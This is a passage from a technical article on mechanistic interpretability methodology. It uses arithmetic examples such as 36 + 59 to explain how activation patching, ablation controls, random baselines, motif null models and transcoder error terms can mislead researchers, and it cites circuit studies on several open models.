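Loading added some information in every format, but entropy was clearly the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether two formats engage the same neurons, but not what those neurons compute. Their results therefore support the view that shared neurons contribute to arithmetic across formats, but do not identify a shared algorithm.

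### Calculating and spelling out

If a model uses the same calculation for arithmetic in digits and in words, its circuits for those two tasks should share more with each other than with a circuit for a task that uses the same expressions without calculation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* includes such a task as a control. One task asks for the answer to an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3, and another asks for the same answer with everything in words. In the control task, the model only has to spell out the expression as "two times one plus three".

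The study found circuits for each task in five models, keeping the top 2.5% of connections, and ran every circuit on every task. The next table gives the faithfulness of four circuits on sums written in digits. The last comes from an unrelated language task, naming the category something belongs to, such as "flower" for roses.

| Model | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Naming a category |
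|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuit for sums in words works almost as well on digits as the circuit for digits itself. This is good evidence that something transfers, and a shared answer token cannot explain it, since one task requires "5" and the other "five". But the circuit for spelling out, which was not selected for any calculation, recovers between two-thirds and 85% of the same score. The circuit for sums in words scores only 0.09 to 0.17 higher than the circuit for spelling out in these models, and only 0.01 higher in Gemma-2-2B.

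Spelling out may need many of the same preliminary steps as doing sums, such as finding the numbers and bringing them to the end of the prompt. The spelling circuits may also contain connections they don't need. They transferred less well to sums when the researchers used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task. The main experiments evaluate only the first token of each answer, which for spelling out is just the first number in the expression.

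In the same study, connection overlap and faithfulness led to different conclusions. The calculation and spelling circuits shared few connections, yet the spelling circuits did fairly well on sums. The researchers suggest that a few influential connections may support several tasks, and that a count treating all connections equally would understate their importance.

A high cross-task score can also mislead unless it is compared with the scores of circuits that should have nothing to do with the task. In one task, the model has to say which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. Llama-3.1-8B's circuit for sums in digits scored 0.43 on this task, compared with 0.51 for the task's own circuit. The model's circuit for choosing between singular and plural verbs scored 0.40, so the 0.43 is little evidence that adding and parsing share a mechanism.

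### Sums that end in a month

Changing the answer from a numeral to a number word does not change its value. A harder test is a question that requires a sum as a step toward a different answer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism for such sums in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Asked which month is six months after August, the model seems to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. The same mechanism appears to add ordinary numbers and to count forward through the days of the week.

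The calculation uses the circular number codes that researchers had already found in other models. For 6 + 8, some neurons compute whether the sum is even, others compute its remainder after division by 5, and others compute its last digit. Individual neurons had very similar activation patterns across the four tasks Goodfire compared.

Shared output does not easily explain this result, because a neuron that only helps the model write "14" would not help it write "February". The mechanism is also in layer 18, just before the point where probes could read the answer in the closely related Llama 3 8B. To test the mechanism, Goodfire changed the sum along all the circles at once while the model answered a question about months, and the month changed accordingly. However, the intervention was many times larger than anything that occurs naturally, and Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the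 account incomplete. The test shows that later layers can turn a sum into a month, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do.

### Moving an operation

Researchers can also try to transfer only the operation, without the donor's answer. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the integers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. The model can be asked for the next or previous item in either sequence, and both sequences wrap around.

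For the number 3, Shan subtracted the activation for "next" from the activation for "previous":

Δ(3) = h(previous, 3) − h(next, 3)

She added this difference to the activation for "next" on the letter i. The normal answer is j, but if the difference carries the operation, the answer should move towards h. Copying the donor's answer from the number task, 2 or 4, would not give the right letter. The patch covered layers 20 and 21, just before the layer at which answers began to transfer.

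On average, the intervention closed 55% of the gap between the model's preference under "next" and its preference under "previous". Random changes of the same size closed about 3%, but differences taken from the wrong pair of operations closed 29%, so about half of the effect does not depend on having the right operation. One possible reason is that some of the wrong differences also weaken "next", which is enough to raise the score.

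Of the 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations that Shan specified in advance, only this one passed in both halves of the experiment. Many of the others did not qualify because the model answered them too inaccurately. The successful combination was also easier to pass because the previous item is always two places before the next one, so the difference might simply move an answer back by two. Shan also used an operation that reflects the sequence, turning 3 into 12. A fixed shift would fail there because the change in the answer depends on the starting point. No combination involving reflection passed both halves.

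## Interventions and controls that tell the explanations apart

In "calc: 36+59=", the addition, the answer, the two numbers and the wording occur together, so features for any of them will be active. To find out which one a recurring feature depends on, a researcher has to change one while keeping the others as similar as possible.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations carry the language of the text, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence gives a location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" can reveal the parts that handle the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian translation of the original prompt can reveal the parts that handle the language. Neither patch can reveal a part that works the same way in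 both of the prompts it compares.

### Varying one thing at a time

Suppose feature F recurs in the graphs for sums such as 36 + 59, and feature G has the corresponding place in graphs for sums such as 39 + 59. A researcher runs seven prompts and records whether F is active in each. Wherever it is, they set F to zero and give G the activation that F had. The same kind of swap changed 1995 to 1998 in the *Polymer* citation.

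Each explanation implies something different about G. If F adds, G adds two final 9s. If F is an answer feature, G promotes numerals ending in 8. If F is a number feature, G represents two final 9s, regardless of how the model uses them. If F is a template feature, F and G are the same feature, so the swap changes nothing.

The constructed table shows predictions, not experimental results. "Active, 98" means that F should be active and the model should answer 98 after the swap. Where F is inactive, the researcher does not intervene.

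| Prompt | Right answer | Addition | Answer | Number | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calc: 36+59= | 95 | Active, 98 | Active, 98 | Active, 98 | Active, 95 |
| The number after 94 is | 95 | Inactive | Active, 98 | Inactive | Inactive |
| calc: 59-36= | 23 | Inactive | Inactive | Active, 20 | Active, 23 |
| 36 apples and 59 more make | 95 | Active, 98 | Active, 98 | Active, 98 | Inactive |
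| In words, 36 plus 59 is ninety- | five | Active, eight | Inactive | Active, eight | Inactive |
| Is 36+59 odd or even? | odd | Active, even | Inactive | Active, even | Inactive |
| calc: 84/42= | 2 | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active, 2 |

The answer to the original sum would change from 95 to 98 under three of the four explanations: that F adds, that it only promotes a final 5, or that it only represents the digits. The change therefore does not show that F adds. The apples prompt rules out a feature tied to "calc:", but it does not separate these three explanations either.

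Only the subtraction prompt tests whether F responds to addition or just to numbers, so the researcher should include several prompts that contain numbers without adding them, such as 36 × 59 or a list of house numbers. The choice of subtraction also matters, because the model could work out 95 − 36 from 36 + 59 = 95, and F might then be active even if it only adds. Using 59 − 36 avoids this problem because 6 + 9 offers no such shortcut.

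"The number after 94" is a good test for an answer feature because the model probably doesn't need 6 + 9 to answer it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that found, in several model families, "successor heads" that help models move to the next item in a sequence. Finding the next number can also be described as adding 1, so a more general addition feature might be active, but a lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 should not be.

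A model that answers in words will probably write "ninety" before "five", and the last digit may not matter until the second step, so the prompt already includes "ninety-". An answer feature could also be more abstract and promote a final 5 in any format, which would make it active on this prompt too. That feature should still be active after 94, but the addition feature should not.

The model can answer the odd-or-even question without adding, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd. If F is inactive, the model may have used this shortcut. A better question is whether the last digit of 36 + 59 is greater than 6. The answer is no if the last digit is 5 and yes if it is 8, and the model can't work it out from whether 36 and 59 are odd or even.

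A selection effect has no column because it predicts no particular pattern, only that any pattern the researcher finds will weaken or disappear with new numbers, new wording or a newly trained dictionary. Each row therefore needs many number pairs, and the results will probably be mixed. For example, if F is strongly active on sums and weakly active after 94, it may both add and promote the answer.

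### Choosing a donor

Activation patching requires a similar choice. For 36 + 59, a researcher could choose among donors like these.

| Donor prompt | Donor's answer | What differs | What the patch cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| calc: 46+59= | 105 | The first number's size and the answer's size | Features for the last digits |
| calc: 37+58= | 95 | The digits that the model combines | Features for the answer |
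| calc: 39+59= | 98 | One last digit and the answer | Features for the plus sign or template |
| calc: 36-59= | −23 | The operation and the answer | Features for the numbers |

As with the patches between code and symbols, patching from a donor prompt with a different answer shows whether the patch moves that answer into the target prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why such a transfer is likely in late layers. A late component in the donor run has already received the results of everything before it, so copying its activation can be enough to restore an answer.

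The donor 37 + 58 is a useful check because its answer is also 95. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 7 + 8 should leave the answer unchanged. If the model answers 97, the patch has probably disrupted something else, and the researcher should be less confident in the result for 39 + 59.

The result of a patch also depends on whether it disrupts a feature or inserts one. The lookup-table feature acts as an AND gate because it needs both a final 6 and a final 9. Disrupting either input in 36 + 59 should disable it, but inserting a final 6 into 31 + 52 should not activate it, because there is still no 9. Two features form an OR gate if either is enough to produce the answer. In that case, disrupting only one has little effect, but inserting either one restores the answer. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore miss part of a mechanism.

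### Why random units are not enough

Any intervention might do some damage, so researchers also intervene on random features as a control. These should come from the same layer as the feature being tested and be about as active on the same prompts. A feature drawn completely at random from Haiku's transcoder has only about a 1 in 130,000 chance of being active on an average token. Suppressing an inactive feature does nothing, so almost any active feature would look important by comparison.

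Comparing F with random features, even well-matched ones, cannot rule out that F is an answer feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppressing F lowers the probability of 95 from 90% to 30%, while suppressing a matched random feature lowers it to 88%. We would expect this result if F adds 6 and 9, but also if F only promotes numerals ending in 5, because most random features don't promote those numerals. Using 10,000 random features instead of 100 would make the comparison more precise but would not help separate the two explanations.

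Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their study of evidence counting. A more useful control would suppress other features that share with F the property the researcher wants to rule out as an explanation. For example, they could suppress other features that promote numerals ending in 5 as strongly as F does, and ask the model whether the last digit of 36 + 59 is greater than 6. If F adds, suppressing it should hurt the model's performance on this question more than suppressing those features does.

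The conclusion that a random control supports also depends on how the random units are chosen. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared published circuits with 100 random ones of various sizes, each built from connected paths that run from the model's input to its output. They tested whether a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100.

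Removing any one of four published circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of one of the four, a circuit for completing argument names in Python documentation. The first comparison, which is easier to pass, shows only that the connections in the circuit matter more than those outside it.

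Shi and colleagues also found that removing the greater-than circuit did more damage than removing every connection. They removed a connection by giving it activations from a corrupted prompt. If every connection receives those activations, the model gives its answer to the corrupted prompt, but if only the circuit does, the remaining connections can apparently push the model further towards a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when they used zero ablation instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

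### Fixing the units before the test

If a researcher selects new units for every condition, the method will return some units each time, and similarities between the results may come from the method itself. Selecting units on one set of prompts and testing the same units on another is more informative. For 36 + 59, this means choosing F using plain sums and writing down the predictions before running the other prompts.

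Li and colleagues tested fixed sets of heads on 256 pairs of answer words, with four arrangements of their symbols. In only 6% of the 1,024 combinations, ablating the heads removed at least 85% of the counting effect and patching them reproduced at least 70% of it. These thresholds are strict, so the heads may have had some influence in many of the other cases. But the result shows that a mechanism can look much weaker when researchers can't reselect its heads for each answer format.

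Selection also makes chance results look better, and fixing the units doesn't show by how much. For one of the four arrangements, Li and colleagues repeated the whole selection procedure 99 times with shuffled labels. None of the shuffled runs did as well as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 repetitions. This is a better baseline than random heads because each shuffled run included the same search for a good set. The result is still no evidence against an answer feature, because an answer feature would also depend on the real labels.

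### Suppressing the feature in other tasks

Cross-task ablation, the basis of the specificity gap, can also show whether a single feature matters specifically for addition. The researcher should include tasks with 6 + 9, tasks without it, and tasks that have an answer ending in 5 but require no addition.

Some tasks are easier to disrupt than others, so the researcher needs the random control on every task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that suppressing F lowers accuracy by 40 points on sums and 5 points on capital cities. Those results alone would suggest that F is specific to addition. If suppressing matched random features lowers accuracy by 35 points on sums and 3 points on capitals, however, most of the difference comes from sums being easier to disrupt.

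### Testing connections and repeating the search

One feature can have several uses. For example, a feature F might send its output both to a feature for sums ending in 5 and directly to the logits. Suppressing F removes both effects, while an edge-level test can remove one connection at a time. If the direct connection to the logits accounts for all of F's influence, F is acting as an answer feature in this prompt, regardless of what activated it.

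The same distinction matters when researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections can greatly inflate a circuit's accuracy, but the bias can also go the other way. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the published circuit for indirect object identification, which its discoverers had specified as connections but tested as whole heads. Faithfulness was 87% in the original test. With only the specified connections and token positions kept, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's logits favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model's did. Some of the omitted connections presumably lower the right name's logit.

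Random sets of connections used as controls should also form paths from the input to the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that all 75 of their circuits outperformed 100 random sets of the same size. But those sets didn't have to connect the input to the output, so many may have carried no information. Even connections that EAP-IG ranked highly kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG scores connections separately, which can leave gaps in the path. The connected random circuits that Shi and colleagues used are a harder test.

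Repeating the extraction on different samples of the same task shows the most overlap to expect between tasks. If circuits from two samples of plain sums overlap by only 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 between plain sums and apple problems is high. For a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting the small differences between conditions took two to five searches per condition. Keeping only the connections found in most searches also raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

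### Null models for recurring patterns

Two graphs can also share a pattern of connections without sharing any features. One common pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B. For example, a feature for "ends in 6" might influence a feature for sums ending in 5 both directly and through the lookup-table feature. Researchers who study networks call such patterns motifs if they occur more often than in comparable random graphs. The usual measure is

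z = (observed count − average count in random graphs) / standard deviation in random graphs

The result of the comparison depends on how the random graphs are built. They should keep each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections, because a few highly connected nodes can produce many loops. In an attribution graph, they should also keep the direction of the model's computation, from earlier layers to later ones.

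Ignoring that direction can produce a very large z-score for a pattern that follows entirely from the order of the layers. Three nodes that are all connected to one another form a triangle, and its three connections can be directed in eight ways. Two of these are cycles and six are feedforward loops. An attribution graph cannot contain cycles, so all of its triangles are feedforward loops. If it has 1,000 triangles, assigning directions at random would give 750 feedforward loops on average, with a standard deviation of about 13.7, so the z-score is about 18.

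The same problem occurs outside AI. *People, Places & Things* (2026), which analyses networks of research and development projects, warns that its random graphs do not fully follow the order of events. They may contain more cycles than the real network, and so lose more connections when the analysis removes those cycles. This would make some patterns in the real network look more unusual than they are.

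Z-scores also grow with the size of a graph. If a graph consists of four separate copies of a smaller one, the difference from the expected count is four times as large, but the standard deviation only doubles, so the z-score doubles. Researchers who compare graphs of different sizes need to correct for this.

Even a correct null model tests only whether a pattern is unusual. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) found that one pattern was far less common than expected in the network it examined, and that this result did not depend on any single node, but it could not determine which classes of nodes were responsible. Feedforward loops in the graphs for 36 + 59 and for a journal citation could contain completely different features. To support a claim of reuse, a researcher would have to find the same features in the same positions and test them with interventions.

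### Zero, mean and other replacement values

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the original activation. Suppose a unit adds 4 to the logit of every number whenever a number should come next. Setting the unit to zero removes this contribution and may make the model output a word instead. Replacing its activation with its average over many addition problems leaves the contribution almost unchanged. Zero ablation will therefore tend to include this unit in the circuit for every numerical task, while mean ablation over addition problems will leave it out.

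Miller and colleagues make the same point about indirect object identification. Zero ablation is suitable for finding everything the model needs, including the mechanism that recognises that a name should come next, while mean ablation is suitable for finding how the model then chooses between names. They argue that a circuit can be correct for a set of prompts only once the researcher has specified the ablation.

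Miller and colleagues showed that the type of ablation can change which connections belong in a circuit. They used a small transformer with a known program, which calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing its activations with those from another prompt preserves the positions, so under that method the connection is unnecessary. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the search and the reference circuit used the same type of ablation.

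An effect that appears with only one replacement value deserves suspicion. In the study of copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one band of word frequencies helped slightly more in their own band. This advantage was statistically significant when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when they used averages. It also nearly disappeared when they used zeros, although zero ablation reduced the larger models' performance almost to chance, which left little room to detect a difference.

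### When the measurement misleads

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that different ways of measuring the output and corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend measuring the difference in logits, but warn that a patch that damages the model can appear to restore the answer. In an invented example, a corrupted prompt gives 98 a logit of 12 and 95 a logit of 7, and a patch that disrupts the model lowers both to 5. The logit of 95 minus that of 98 rises from −5 to 0, as if the patch had partly restored 95, even though the logit of 95 has fallen. Researchers should therefore check both logits as well as the difference.

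Average faithfulness scores can also mislead, because they depend on how the average is calculated. Suppose the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit alone has margins of 2 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives a faithfulness of 61%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 500%, which average 275%. Miller and colleagues found that this choice substantially changed the score of the indirect-object circuit. They also found that a circuit could match the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

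### Backup components

If suppressing F has little effect, another part of the model may have taken over. In indirect object identification, ablating one of the heads that copy the right name makes backup heads copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if F normally adds 4 to the logit for "95", suppressing F might lower that logit by only 1.2.

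Backup components can make a feature look less important than it is, but they rarely hide it completely. A small effect from suppressing F alone is therefore not good evidence that the model doesn't use it. The researcher can also suppress F together with other features for 6 + 9, or test whether inserting F is enough to produce the answer.

### Patches that open dormant pathways

Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of a model that are inactive in normal operation but affect the output after an intervention. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two features normally take the values (2, 0) or (0, 2), and that a later unit calculates

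max(0, x + y − 3)

This unit is inactive in both cases, because 2 − 3 is negative. But if a researcher copies the first feature's value from one prompt into the other, the features become (2, 2) and the unit's activation is 1. If the unit promotes 98, the patch will change the answer through a pathway the model never normally uses. Replacing both features with their averages gives (1, 1), which is just as unnatural but leaves the unit inactive, so an unnatural state doesn't always cause this problem.

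Researchers disagree about how often such pathways matter. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a selected direction can succeed through a dormant pathway, while another group questioned how common this is in practice. Later work found that several kinds of intervention, as well as sparse autoencoder reconstructions, produce unnatural activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on normal benchmark prompts, so that researchers can test whether a detection method identifies the interventions that work through them.

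One such method is available in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text. It records each component's normal activations and calculates how far a patched activation a is from their average μ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here Σ describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. By default, the library flags any patch with D above 2 and labels it harmful if it also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference.

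This warning is useful but not conclusive. For normally distributed activations, a typical value of D is about the square root of the number of dimensions, so an ordinary activation with 100 dimensions would have a D of about 10. Unless the threshold accounts for this, it will flag almost everything. The library also classifies a flagged patch only by the size of its effect, so it can't determine whether the effect came through a pathway that the model normally uses.

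The safest interventions use values from real prompts and work at normal strength. Experiments that set features to the negative of their normal activation or amplify them several times therefore warrant some caution. Their results are more reassuring if the answer changes gradually as the intervention gets stronger and already moves in the predicted direction at normal strength.

### What the transcoder leaves out

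Transcoder features don't capture everything an MLP block does. Suppose a block writes 10 units in the direction for answers ending in 5. The transcoder's features account for 7 of these, including 5 from F, and the error term accounts for the other 3. Suppressing F removes its 5 units, but the error term still contributes 3 and may still carry information about 6 + 9.

This can lead to two kinds of mistake. The researcher may underestimate how much F matters because the error term supports the original answer. Or F may be missing from the graph for another prompt because the transcoder reconstructs that prompt less well, even though the model does the same calculation.

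A researcher can check the features against the original model by patching the block's whole output from 39 + 59 into 36 + 59, and then patching only the part that the features reconstruct. If the first patch gives 98 and the second doesn't, the error term contains something important, and it would be wrong to claim that the features explain how the model adds.

### From cheap tests to costly ones

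The tests below start with those that only require looking at the feature or running the model, so a researcher can reject some explanations before doing more demanding work. Each claim applies only to the prompts and models tested.

| Test | Main cost | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Project F onto the vocabulary | A dot product per token | F directly promotes certain outputs |
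| Record F on the seven kinds of prompt | One run per prompt | F is active when the model has to add 6 and 9 |
| Measure recurrence on unrelated prompts | Many runs | F recurs more than common features do by chance |
| Suppress F and matched active features | Several runs per prompt | The answer depends on F in particular |
| Swap F for G on new answer formats | Several runs per prompt, and finding G | F carries information about the sum that the model can use for different answers |
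| Suppress F on other tasks | New datasets and controls | F matters more for addition than for the other tasks |
| Test connections, other ablations and repeated searches | Up to hundreds of GPU-hours | The result does not depend on one analysis |
| Train another dictionary or study another model | Much of the work again | The finding extends beyond one dictionary or model |

A researcher can often stop early. If F is as active after 94 as on 36 + 59, and inactive on the question about whether the last digit is greater than 6, the researcher has little reason to use hundreds of GPU-hours studying it as an addition feature. Bayat Makou and colleagues' full search procedure took about 736 GPU-hours on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

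The last step also requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained from nine random starting points. Strong heads of this kind usually appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied considerably. To find F in another model, a researcher should therefore search anywhere in the network for a feature that behaves like F on the seven prompts.
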